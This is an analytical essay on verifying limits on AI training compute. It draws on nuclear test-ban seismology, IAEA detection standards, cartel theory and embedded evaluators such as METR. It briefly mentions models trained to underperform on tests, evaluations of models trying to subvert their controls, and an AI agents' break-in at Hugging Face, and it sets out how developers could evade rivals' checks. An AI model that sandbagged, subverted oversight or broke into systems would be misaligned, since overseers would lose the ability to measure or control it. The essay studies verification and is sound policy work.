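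Van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993) gives a detailed account. Analysts converted the strength of the seismic waves into a yield with a formula based mostly on American tests in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits it well, so the same bomb looked bigger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

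Once the treaty took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration privately protested. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. Tests near the limit therefore still looked like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

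Critics of arms control used the charges. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), for example, treated the alleged violations as fact and as a reason to insist on "ironclad" verification before signing any other agreement. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, called the claims of cheating incorrect and attributed them to a failure to allow for geology.

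Congress's technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, reached the same conclusion. Their *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, all within the scatter expected if the Soviets were complying. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Van der Vink directed that study, so it doesn't independently confirm his later article. He and Paine also both wanted tighter limits on testing. But Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, had also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

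Part of the dispute came from misreading the factor of 2. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or below, and two such tests had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of both doing so. Yet a Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. In February 1990 the government dropped the word "likely" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

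By then the two countries had both measured the same explosions in their Joint Verification Experiment, which consisted of two tests in 1988. The first was in Nevada on August 17 and the second near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September, as a White House statement had announced (Reagan Library, 1988). Scientists from each side took readings at the other's site. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole near the bomb. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured 140. American officials insisted that the test had been within the limit, and it may well have been, since CORRTEX had an error of about 30%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with leading to ratification on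 December 11, 1990.

AI companies could calibrate their estimates in the same way. A laboratory that estimates a competitor's token count from its own training practices makes the same mistake as a seismologist who applies a Nevada formula to explosions in Kazakhstan. If each company let an auditor confirm the size, token count and post-training compute of a few older models, the others could test their methods on those models and correct for the difference. In the earlier example, removing the half of the error that all of a developer's models share would reduce the combined error for four models to 1.8, about as good as the seismologists'. The companies could also copy a provision that allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year.

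The calibration would go out of date quickly, though, because a developer may change its training methods with every release, whereas geology stays the same for millions of years. The seismologists also had more than 200 Soviet tests to compare, and a leading AI company releases only a handful of major models a year.

The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a cheating country couldn't exploit random error, because it couldn't predict the direction of the error on a given test. An AI company, however, can predict how large its model will appear to rivals by running the same benchmarks, timing the same replies and asking the same obscure questions before release. If the result suggests a breach, the company can change the price, train the model to decline more questions or keep it in-house.

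The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the twofold error because they thought a single undetected test within that range would give the Soviets little military advantage. A factor of 5.5 is harder to accept. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 5.5-fold increase would add nearly 7 points, or about six months of progress at the recent pace.

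## How long a breach can go unseen

A rival's estimate of training compute is late as well as rough. The rival can't start measuring until the company releases the model, and by then the company has usually had it for weeks or months. The detection lag runs from the start of a breach until the rival has enough evidence to act. It includes the training run, internal testing and use, the release, the rival's measurements, and the argument over whether those measurements prove a breach.

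### Before release

Under a compute ceiling, a breach starts when the training run passes the limit, which can happen early in the run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each average 10^15 operations a second, and it trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP under a limit of 10^26. At a combined 10^20 operations a second, the run takes 58 days and passes the limit on the 12th. If the company used only half its chips, perhaps to keep the rest serving customers, the run would take twice as long. DeepSeek-V3's much smaller run took 57 days on 2,048 chips in 2024.

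A breach of a capability ceiling begins later, when the model first exceeds the ceiling. That could happen in the middle of reinforcement learning, and the developer might not know until it ran its own tests.

Developers rarely say how long they keep a finished model to themselves. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) found only that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear to have been used internally" before release.

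 The cases with published dates are few:

| Model | Clock starts | Outsiders get access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ends, August 8, 2022 | General release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testing starts, July 2025 | General release, August 2025 | At least 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use starts, February 24, 2026 | Selected partners, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
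| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use starts, February 24, 2026 | General release of a similar model, June 9, 2026 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed | First release, September 3, 2026 | Unknown |

The date GPT-4's training ended comes from a post that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared four years later, according to a Xinzhiyuan article reprinted by 华尔街见闻. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put GPT-4's internal use at about six months. For GPT-5, they found only that the evaluator METR had access for three weeks before release, and OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer.

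The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are the most precise, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives them. Staff got an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic then decided that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to everyone, and on April 7 it offered access to a small group of partners for defensive work. Ordinary customers could never test that model. Their first chance to test a similar one came with Fable 5, which launched on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

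*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". The second stage of the lag can therefore begin before the first has ended.

Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4. That may no longer hold, because security worries now delay releases. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed releasing Astra earlier in the year because of its hacking ability. Hale (2026) reported that the company also pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September. A company in breach could also cite security worries, perhaps truthfully, to explain why it was holding a model back.

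### Measurement and agreement

Capability scores appear almost as soon as a model goes on sale. Epoch AI's newsletter had an index score for Claude Fable 5.2 two days after Anthropic released it. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on October 28, when only selected users had access to the model. A rival that checks a rate limit by looking for a change in the trend needs longer, because the method Ho and colleagues tested took two or three months to detect a doubling of the pace.

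Erdil published his estimate of GPT-4o's size in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released the model. Li's test of obscure facts is quicker, because anyone who has already calibrated it can run it on a new model in a day. A competitor with its own questions and reference models could probably have a first estimate of training compute within two weeks.

Filters can slow a rival's efforts to measure a released model's capabilities. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes classifiers that block distillation attempts and requests about pretraining pipelines, large-scale training infrastructure and chip design. Through the API, a blocked request returns a refusal by default. In the app, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. A rival testing how much Fable 5 could help build the next model would therefore have seen refusals or Opus 4.8's answers,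 not what Fable 5 could do.

Agreeing on what the measurements mean is the least predictable stage. The dispute over Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 began in April 2026 and had lasted at least two months by the time of his revision, which covers models released as late as June. His figure and the replicators' still differed by a factor of three, though nobody in that dispute had as much at stake as a company accused of cheating would. In the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, the American government kept alleging "likely" violations for nine years.

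Companies could shorten this stage by deciding in advance which tests count and what result would justify an inspection. They would have to keep revising the tests, for the same reasons Epoch has to keep revising its index.

### A breach that begins in January

Suppose the same company with 100,000 chips starts its training run on January 1. Staff get an early version of the model on March 15, about two weeks after pretraining ends. Rivals need two weeks from general release to estimate the model's training compute.

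In the fast case, the company releases the model three weeks after staff first use it, and the parties have already agreed what counts as proof. In the middle case, the company waits 15 weeks, and the parties then argue for two months. The 15 weeks is the gap between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. In the slow case, the company releases the model seven months after training, as happened with GPT-4, and the parties again argue for two months.

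| Event | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run passes the limit | January 12 | January 12 | January 12 |
| Pretraining ends | February 27 | February 27 | February 27 |
| Staff start using the model | March 15 | March 15 | March 15 |
| General release | April 5 | June 28 | October 3 |
| Rivals have an estimate | April 19 | July 12 | October 17 |
| Parties accept the evidence | April 19 | September 12 | December 17 |
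| Detection lag | 14 weeks | 8 months | 11 months |

All three cases assume that the estimate is good enough to support an accusation. If a company were at five times the limit, a cautious rival would accuse it slightly less than half the time, given the errors worked out earlier. Otherwise the rival would have to wait for another release or another kind of evidence.

By September 12, in the middle case, the company has had eleven weeks of sales and six months of internal use. It has the parameters, which it can copy in minutes, and any training data and smaller models it has made with them. Its chips could have completed three more runs of the same size since February.

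The company may benefit most from the six months of internal use. Suppose the illicit model speeds up its research by a factor of 1.9, METR's estimate for Anthropic, while the best permitted model would have sped it up by a factor of 1.5. In six months, the company would do 11.4 months' worth of unassisted research instead of 9. Research alone would then give it a lead of 2.4 months' worth, and it would keep what its researchers had learned even if it were ordered to delete the model.

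Training with five times the permitted compute adds roughly 6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a little over five months of progress at the recent pace. If the other companies kept improving at that pace, they would match the illicit model within the eight months it took to prove the breach. An agreement that slowed them down would make the violator's lead last longer.

Open-weight developers catch up even faster. Epoch AI found in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of 8 index points, or four months. In the middle case, an open-weight developer outside the agreement could therefore catch up with the best permitted model twice before the parties established that one of them had cheated.

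The evidence may become unavailable. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026. If a company replaces its models that quickly and withdraws the old ones, rivals may be unable to repeat a disputed measurement because the model is no longer on sale.

### Models that stay inside the company

If the company never releases the model, the January timeline ends when staff start using it. Anthropic disclosed such a model in its August 2026 risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used "Model 2" heavily, alongside Mythos 5, and that it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release.

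Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives scores from a test of how well each model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2, which Anthropic kept in-house, scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A competitor who had studied every Anthropic product that summer would have found no sign of it. Mowshowitz suggests several innocent reasons for not releasing Model 2, for example that it might be specialised for internal work. The model broke no agreement, and nothing published shows whether it needed a large new training run.

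Even a voluntary disclosure is delayed. The report Anthropic published on August 14 covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. California's SB 53 requires summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. If a quarterly report also took a month to prepare, a model that staff began using just after one cut-off date could go unreported for four months.

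Unreleased models seem to have pulled further ahead since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

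The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Competitors can infer from results like these that a stronger model exists, but not how much compute went into it. A company hiding a breach could withhold such results.

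Companies have the most reason to keep their best model internal when it is good at AI research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to sell such models because their customers include competitors. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that companies would train a large base model, never release it, and distil it into the cheaper models they sell. Twenty people is a small sample, but the prediction is close to what some of Mills's sources now recommend.

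Internal use matters more if each model helps to build the next. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5 that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. But by September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. If he is right, a violator's gains compound during the lag. It could use an illicit model to find better training methods, then train a successor within the compute ceiling and release only that. Rivals who measured the successor accurately would find no sign of the breach.

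But companies also have a financial incentive to release their best models early. A model that only staff can use earns nothing directly, and a company that holds back its best work may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April, but it was selling a slightly stronger model two months later. It wrote that it had accepted imprecise filters, which would also block some legitimate requests, so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. An early release would at least give a rival something to measure when trying to detect a breach.

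Because of commercial pressure, most large training runs will probably lead to a product before long. But the product may not be the model that broke the limit, since a company can earn money from a distilled version and keep the original for research.

### Timely detection

Nuclear inspectors have a standard for how quickly they must detect cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, starts from the "conversion time". This is how long a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates in its *Safeguards Glossary* depend on how far along the material already is:

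| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the country has already built every facility it needs, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* states the resulting rule that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, so that inspectors can raise the alarm before the country can finish the bomb. Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium.

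For an AI model, the closest equivalent to conversion time is the time between passing the limit and having a useful model. In the January example, the run passes the limit on January 12 and staff start using the model on March 15, 62 days later. That is similar to the conversion time for plutonium in used fuel. Once training ends, the conversion time is zero because staff can use the model without further processing. This is shorter than for any material on the IAEA's list.

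By this standard, proof comes too late even in the fast case, on April 19, five weeks after the model came into use. In the middle case, it comes six months late. Better measurements would not help, because the rival can't start measuring until the model is released. To catch the breach in time, somebody would have to notice the training run while it was under way, from the chips, the electricity, the company's records or an employee.

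The comparison is too strict in one respect. A country gains most of the advantage of a bomb as soon as it has one, whereas a company gains from a model gradually, by selling it and using it. Proof of a breach can therefore still cut off later gains even if it comes late. Whether that would deter a company depends on what it has already gained and what penalty it faces.

An agreement could also make companies wait before using their own models. AI Futures Project proposes letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, and points out that the public would then normally get a model before the company's own researchers could use it. In the January example, the researchers would have to wait until about December, three months after the proof arrives in the middle case. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's November proposal would end by mid-June,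 before the model was on sale. But a company willing to break a compute ceiling might break the waiting rule too, and enforcing it would take auditors who could see what each internal model was doing. Auditors with that much access could also read the training records, without waiting for a release.

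## Whether detection after release can deter a breach

Proof that comes eight months late can still make a breach a bad decision if the company knew beforehand that the proof would come and would harm the company. Courts usually convict fraudsters long after the money has gone, but the prospect of prison still deters many people from fraud.

The argument against relying on released models has three premises and a conclusion:

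1. A company that would gain from a breach complies only if it expects a likely and costly response.
2. The response has to come before the company has secured its gain.
3. Evidence from a released model comes after that.
4. So evidence from a released model doesn't deter a breach.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise about securing the gain is too strong, as the example of fraud shows. A late response can deter a breach if the company loses more from the response than it gained from the breach. That depends on how much the company gains each month, how long the gains last and how much the response takes away.

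### How late is too late

Economists treat agreements like this as a repeated game, in which the same parties repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. Let c be a company's monthly payoff while everyone complies, and d its monthly payoff while it breaches the limit undetected. Once the others detect the breach and respond, perhaps by dropping the limit and training as fast as they can, its monthly payoff falls to p. Because d is larger than c and p is smaller than c, the company gains from a breach at first but does worse than under compliance once the others respond.

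The company also values a payoff next month at r times the same payoff today, where r is a discount factor below 1. If r is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now. A company that always complies gets c every month, which is worth c + cr + cr² + … = c/(1 − r) today.

A company that breaches gets d for k months, where k is the detection lag. After that it gets p with probability q, the chance that its rivals detect the breach, and otherwise it goes on getting d. The total is

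(d − q r^k (d − p)) / (1 − r)

Compliance pays at least as well as a breach if

q r^k ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

The left side is the chance of detection, reduced to account for the delay. The right side compares what the company gains each month by cheating with what it loses each month once caught.

Suppose c is 10, d is 14 and p is 6. The right side is then 4/8, or 0.5. If detection is certain, 0.9^k stays above 0.5 for about six and a half months, so rivals who respond within that time deter the breach. If the chance of detection is only 60%, they must respond within about one and three quarter months. If it is below 50%, even an instant response doesn't deter the breach.

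In the example of a breach that begins in January, the lag was 14 weeks in the fast case, 8 months in the middle case and 11 months in the slow one. Even certain detection would deter a breach only in the fast case. A cautious rival, who accuses only when its estimate is at least 5.5 times the limit, catches a company at five times the limit 46% of the time. That chance is too low to deter a breach, however quickly the rival works. At ten times the limit, the chance is 72%, which is enough to deter a breach if the lag is no more than three and a half months. The fast case falls just within that range.

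These results depend on invented payoffs and, most of all, on the discount factor, r. With r at 0.9, a payoff a year away counts for only 28% of the same payoff today. That is very impatient for an ordinary business, but r also has to cover the chance that the agreement collapses for some other reason. A company that expects the agreement to last would have a higher r and be much easier to deter. If r were 0.98, certain detection would deter for lags of up to 34 months, and a 60% chance of detection would deter for lags of up to 9 months.

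### If the lead becomes permanent

The calculation assumes that the response eliminates the violator's lead. If the violator has locked in part of that lead before being caught, p is higher and the response takes away less. Only p varies in the table.

| Monthly payoff after detection | Longest lag that deters, detection certain | Longest lag that deters, 60% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 months | 5.6 months |
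| 6 | 6.6 months | 1.7 months |
| 8 | 3.8 months | none |
| 9 | 2.1 months | none |
| 12 | none | none |

In the last row, the company gets 14 a month before detection and 12 afterwards, both more than the 10 it would get by complying. The right side of the condition is 4/2, or 2. The left side is a probability reduced for delay, so it can't exceed 1, and the original argument against late checks is correct in this case.

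It is uncertain how close AI development is to that row. If competitors keep improving at the recent pace, they could erase the lead from training at five times the limit in a little over five months. But if the best model does much of the work of building its successor, the company that owns it may pull further ahead each month, and exposing the original breach won't slow the company down.

Deterrence may also be the wrong standard. AI Futures Project argues that after-the-fact evaluation does not work when even one failure would be irreversible and unacceptable. A penalty that stops nine out of ten would-be violators works very well against price fixing, but it is inadequate if the tenth loses control of a dangerous system, because a fine cannot undo the damage.

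### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Much of this reasoning comes from the study of cartels, groups of sellers who agree to keep prices high. Each member can gain by secretly discounting, much as a developer can gain by secretly training past a limit. Stigler (1964) called policing such an agreement a problem in the theory of information. A cartel member can't see its rivals' private discounts, but it can see its own customers leave. Since a few always do, only a loss much larger than chance would explain suggests that someone is cheating.

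Developers are worse placed than Stigler's sellers because they learn about a competitor only from its occasional releases, while a seller learns something from every sale. Developers also take longer to respond. Stigler expected secret price cuts to disappear once other sellers found them, because those sellers could match them, which they can do the same afternoon. A developer that wanted to match the illicit model in the January example would need about two and a half months to train its own and make it available to its staff. Those months count towards the lag, because the violator keeps its lead in the meantime. If detection is certain, the allowed lag is six and a half months, which leaves about four to find and prove the breach.

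Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled false alarms in 1984. In their model, sellers see only the market price, and a low price can mean either that someone has secretly sold too much or that demand was weak. The sellers choose a trigger price in advance. Whenever the price falls below it, they compete all-out for a fixed period and then go back to cooperating. Nobody in the model ever cheats, so every price war is a response to weak demand, and the sellers know this. They still have to fight these price wars, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

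Under a training limit, a high compute estimate would do the job of the low price, and honest companies would sometimes set it off. A company that may suffer the punishment even if it complies has less reason to comply. If f is the chance that rivals wrongly accuse a compliant company, the condition becomes

r^k × (q(d − p) − f(c − p)) ≥ d − c

The next table applies it to a company choosing between training at the limit and at five times the limit, using the errors worked out earlier for a competing laboratory's estimates.

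| Rival accuses if its estimate is | Chance of catching the breach | Chance of accusing the honest company | Longest lag that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 94% | 50% | 3.1 months |
| Above 2 × the limit | 81% | 25% | 3.0 months |
| Above 5.5 × the limit | 46% | 5% | none |

Even the fast case took 3.2 months, so none of these rules quite works. The two looser rules do about equally well against the cheat, so it is hard to justify the one that wrongly flags half of the honest companies.

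The companies could make false alarms less destructive by agreeing that an adverse estimate suspends the limit for a year instead of ending it for good, much like Green and Porter's fixed-length price war. This would weaken deterrence. If detection is certain, the longest lag that still deters a breach falls from 6.6 months to 5.1.

### What happens after detection

In his 1961 article on arms control, *After Detection—What?*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery alone won't deter a government from violating a treaty. The government also has to fear that the other side's reaction will leave it worse off than if it had complied, and the other side may barely react.

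In March 1935, Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles banned, so nobody needed to detect the breach. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a fleet 35% the size of Britain's.

A developer that catches a competitor cheating could find itself in Britain's position. Its obvious threat is to resume unrestricted training, but that is expensive and slow and revives the danger that led everyone to accept a limit. It might well prefer a damaged agreement to none. If the violator guesses this, it can apologise, promise to comply from now on and keep the model. Its payoff after detection then stays above its payoff from complying, as in the last row of the table on permanent leads. Conversely, a company tired of the limit has a reason to accuse a competitor on thin evidence.

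Penalties that fall only on the violator would be easier to carry out. Each company could leave a deposit with a neutral party and lose it after a proven breach. In the original example, with certain proof after eight months, the breach is worth about 5.6 more than compliance in today's terms. Losing a deposit of 13, or 1.3 months of the normal payoff, at the end of those eight months would cancel that gain. If the chance of proof is only 46%, the deposit has to be about 122, a full year's normal payoff. A large enough deposit could deter even a company that expected a permanent lead. With certain proof after eight months and a payoff of 12 a month afterwards, the deposit would have to be about 73.

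Companies may not be able to arrange any of this alone. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, which is why the best theory of how to police such agreements comes from the study of cartels. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A government could also fine a violator or cancel its contracts, which a competitor can't do.

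### The case for late checks

A company that wants to stay ahead has to keep breaking the limit, and each new product gives its rivals another chance to notice. Suppose that every release by a company at five times the limit has a 46% chance of exposing it. The first chance comes after 3.2 months and another follows every four months. The discounted chance of detection is then

0.46 × 0.9^3.2 ÷ (1 − 0.54 × 0.9^4) ≈ 0.51

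That figure is just above the 0.5 needed to deter the breach. With only the first release, it would be 0.33. The true benefit of repetition is smaller, because a developer's models share some errors and repetition adds false alarms. If the first chance of detection came after eight months, repetition would raise the figure only to 0.31.

Some losses also last longer than a lead in models. A bank or government department could write compliance into its contracts, so that it could leave after a proven breach. The company could also lose employees. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors took an interest in those practices once candidates told them so. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but leading researchers can easily find other jobs, and some would not want to work for a company that had cheated on a safety agreement.

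A company that hides its model avoids rivals' measurements but can't sell the model. Suppose a secret breach is worth 11 a month instead of 14, because the model helps only the company's own staff. The condition becomes q r^k ≥ 1/5, and a 30% chance of exposure by a leak would deter the breach for lags of up to 3.8 months. If the secret model were worth less than 10 a month, the company would have no reason to train it. Detection after release therefore works well as a deterrent when a model's value lies in sales, but badly when the model is worth more to the company's own researchers.

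### What inside access adds

Someone inside the company can see a breach while it is happening. In the January example, an auditor who read the chip records every week would know about the breach by January 19, when the company had no finished model to use, copy or sell. In the original example, if detection lags the breach by a week, any chance of detection above about 51% is enough to deter it.

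This is the reasoning behind Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators are the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. No company will let a competitor read its training records, and publishing them would reveal them to every competitor. An outsider trusted by both sides can read the records and report only whether the company kept its commitment. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Cartels have done the same, as when members of the citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports.

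METR has done the most extensive practical work on this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR had the compute figures, which a rival looking only at benchmark scores would not have.

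Those figures did not establish how fast capability was rising. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. A limit on the rate of improvement would therefore be difficult to enforce even with inside access. A compute ceiling suits inside access better, because the auditor can add up chip-hours without interpreting a test.

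Outsiders have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping it from other developers. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for the full report in confidence by December 11.

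Redaction would be less of a problem under a compute ceiling, since rivals need only a yes or no, which reveals very little. But they need to believe the answer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's independence is also doubtful, because by its own account some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

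The point about authority is strong, because a bank can't send its supervisors home, while Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. Amodei's November essay includes embedded evaluators among its principles for legislation, and a law could stop the company from ending the arrangement. But it would not make a handful of evaluators any less friendly with the people they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the current team at six.

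OpenAI's programme is narrower, and none of its four assessors has the job of adding up training compute. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.

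Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. The condition would matter a good deal in a dispute over a breach, because an assessor who heard about an oversized training run from an employee would still need to find the records unless OpenAI confirmed it.

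Checks inside AI companies can at least cover models that the public never sees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

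Evaluators with inside access can also be slow to report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. The review was published on November 5, 16 weeks after that date. That delay is longer than the detection lag in the fast case, so an agreement should require evaluators to report a breach immediately rather than in their next review.

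### Compute records, chips and employees

A compute audit could be much simpler than METR's work at Anthropic, because the auditor only has to convert a run's chip-hours into FLOP and compare the total with the limit. The result should be far more accurate than an estimate with a fold error of 5.5. The main risk is incomplete records. A company might label training as customer service, rent chips through another firm or split a run between data centres.

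To catch this, the auditor needs to know where all the company's chips are, so proposals for international limits often include tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. The auditor can also compare the number of chips a site declares with the electricity it uses. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the 100,000 chips in the January example draw 140 megawatts. If a site uses that much but declares only 50,000 chips, those chips account for only half the power, and the auditor has reason to ask about the rest. But electricity use doesn't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so a company with a large legitimate business could hide an illicit run inside it.

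Employees who know about a breach could report it. AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with potential whistleblowers, backed by legal protection and harsh penalties for companies, might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. Suppose 50 people know about an illicit run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that month is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The real figure could be much lower, because these people are likely to share the same loyalties and stock options, so their decisions are not independent. Interviewing them one by one would help, because each would have to lie to keep the secret instead of just saying nothing.

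Inside access also helps detect whether a company deliberately trained a model to do badly on tests, since a customer can only look for the effects. AI Futures Project proposes having AI auditors review a company's research for signs of this training.

### Limits that a released model could help to check

Released models are most useful for checking limits on what companies sell. Suppose developers agreed that no product may exceed a certain score on a fixed version of a capability index. A breach would begin on the day the product went on sale, and rivals could measure its score within days. With a lag of two weeks, a 53% chance of detection would be enough to deter a breach in the original example, and the chance of detecting a product well above the ceiling would be much higher. A company could train its product to hide the extra ability, but then customers wouldn't pay for that ability.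 The same approach would work for a limit on how much each product may improve on the last.

Such a limit would make sense if the main worry were customers misusing a model, for example to break into computer systems. It would not restrict a stronger model that the company used to automate its own research.

Detection after release is also useful for checking declared training figures. If every developer had to declare each model's size, token count and training compute, a rival would only need to show that a declared number was false, without working out the true one. If a company declared 400 billion total parameters and a test of memorised texts gave a lower bound of 900 billion, the company would have to defend a specific written statement, perhaps to a regulator who could fine it for lying. It could still safely understate the token count, so this check would miss some false declarations.

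Outside measurements also have one advantage over any embedded evaluator, because the company can't redact or end them without taking its product off the market. They can make up for a weak auditor. Suppose an auditor has a 30% chance of catching a run at five times the limit within a week. After discounting, that contributes 0.29 towards the 0.5 needed for deterrence. If the auditor misses the run, rivals have a 46% chance of catching it from the released model after 3.2 months, which contributes another 0.23. The total is 0.52, so the two checks together deter a breach that neither would deter alone. If proof from the release takes eight months, the total falls to 0.43 and the checks no longer deter the breach. The calculation also assumes that the two checks fail independently, but a company that is good at deceiving its auditor has probably prepared for its rivals' checks too.
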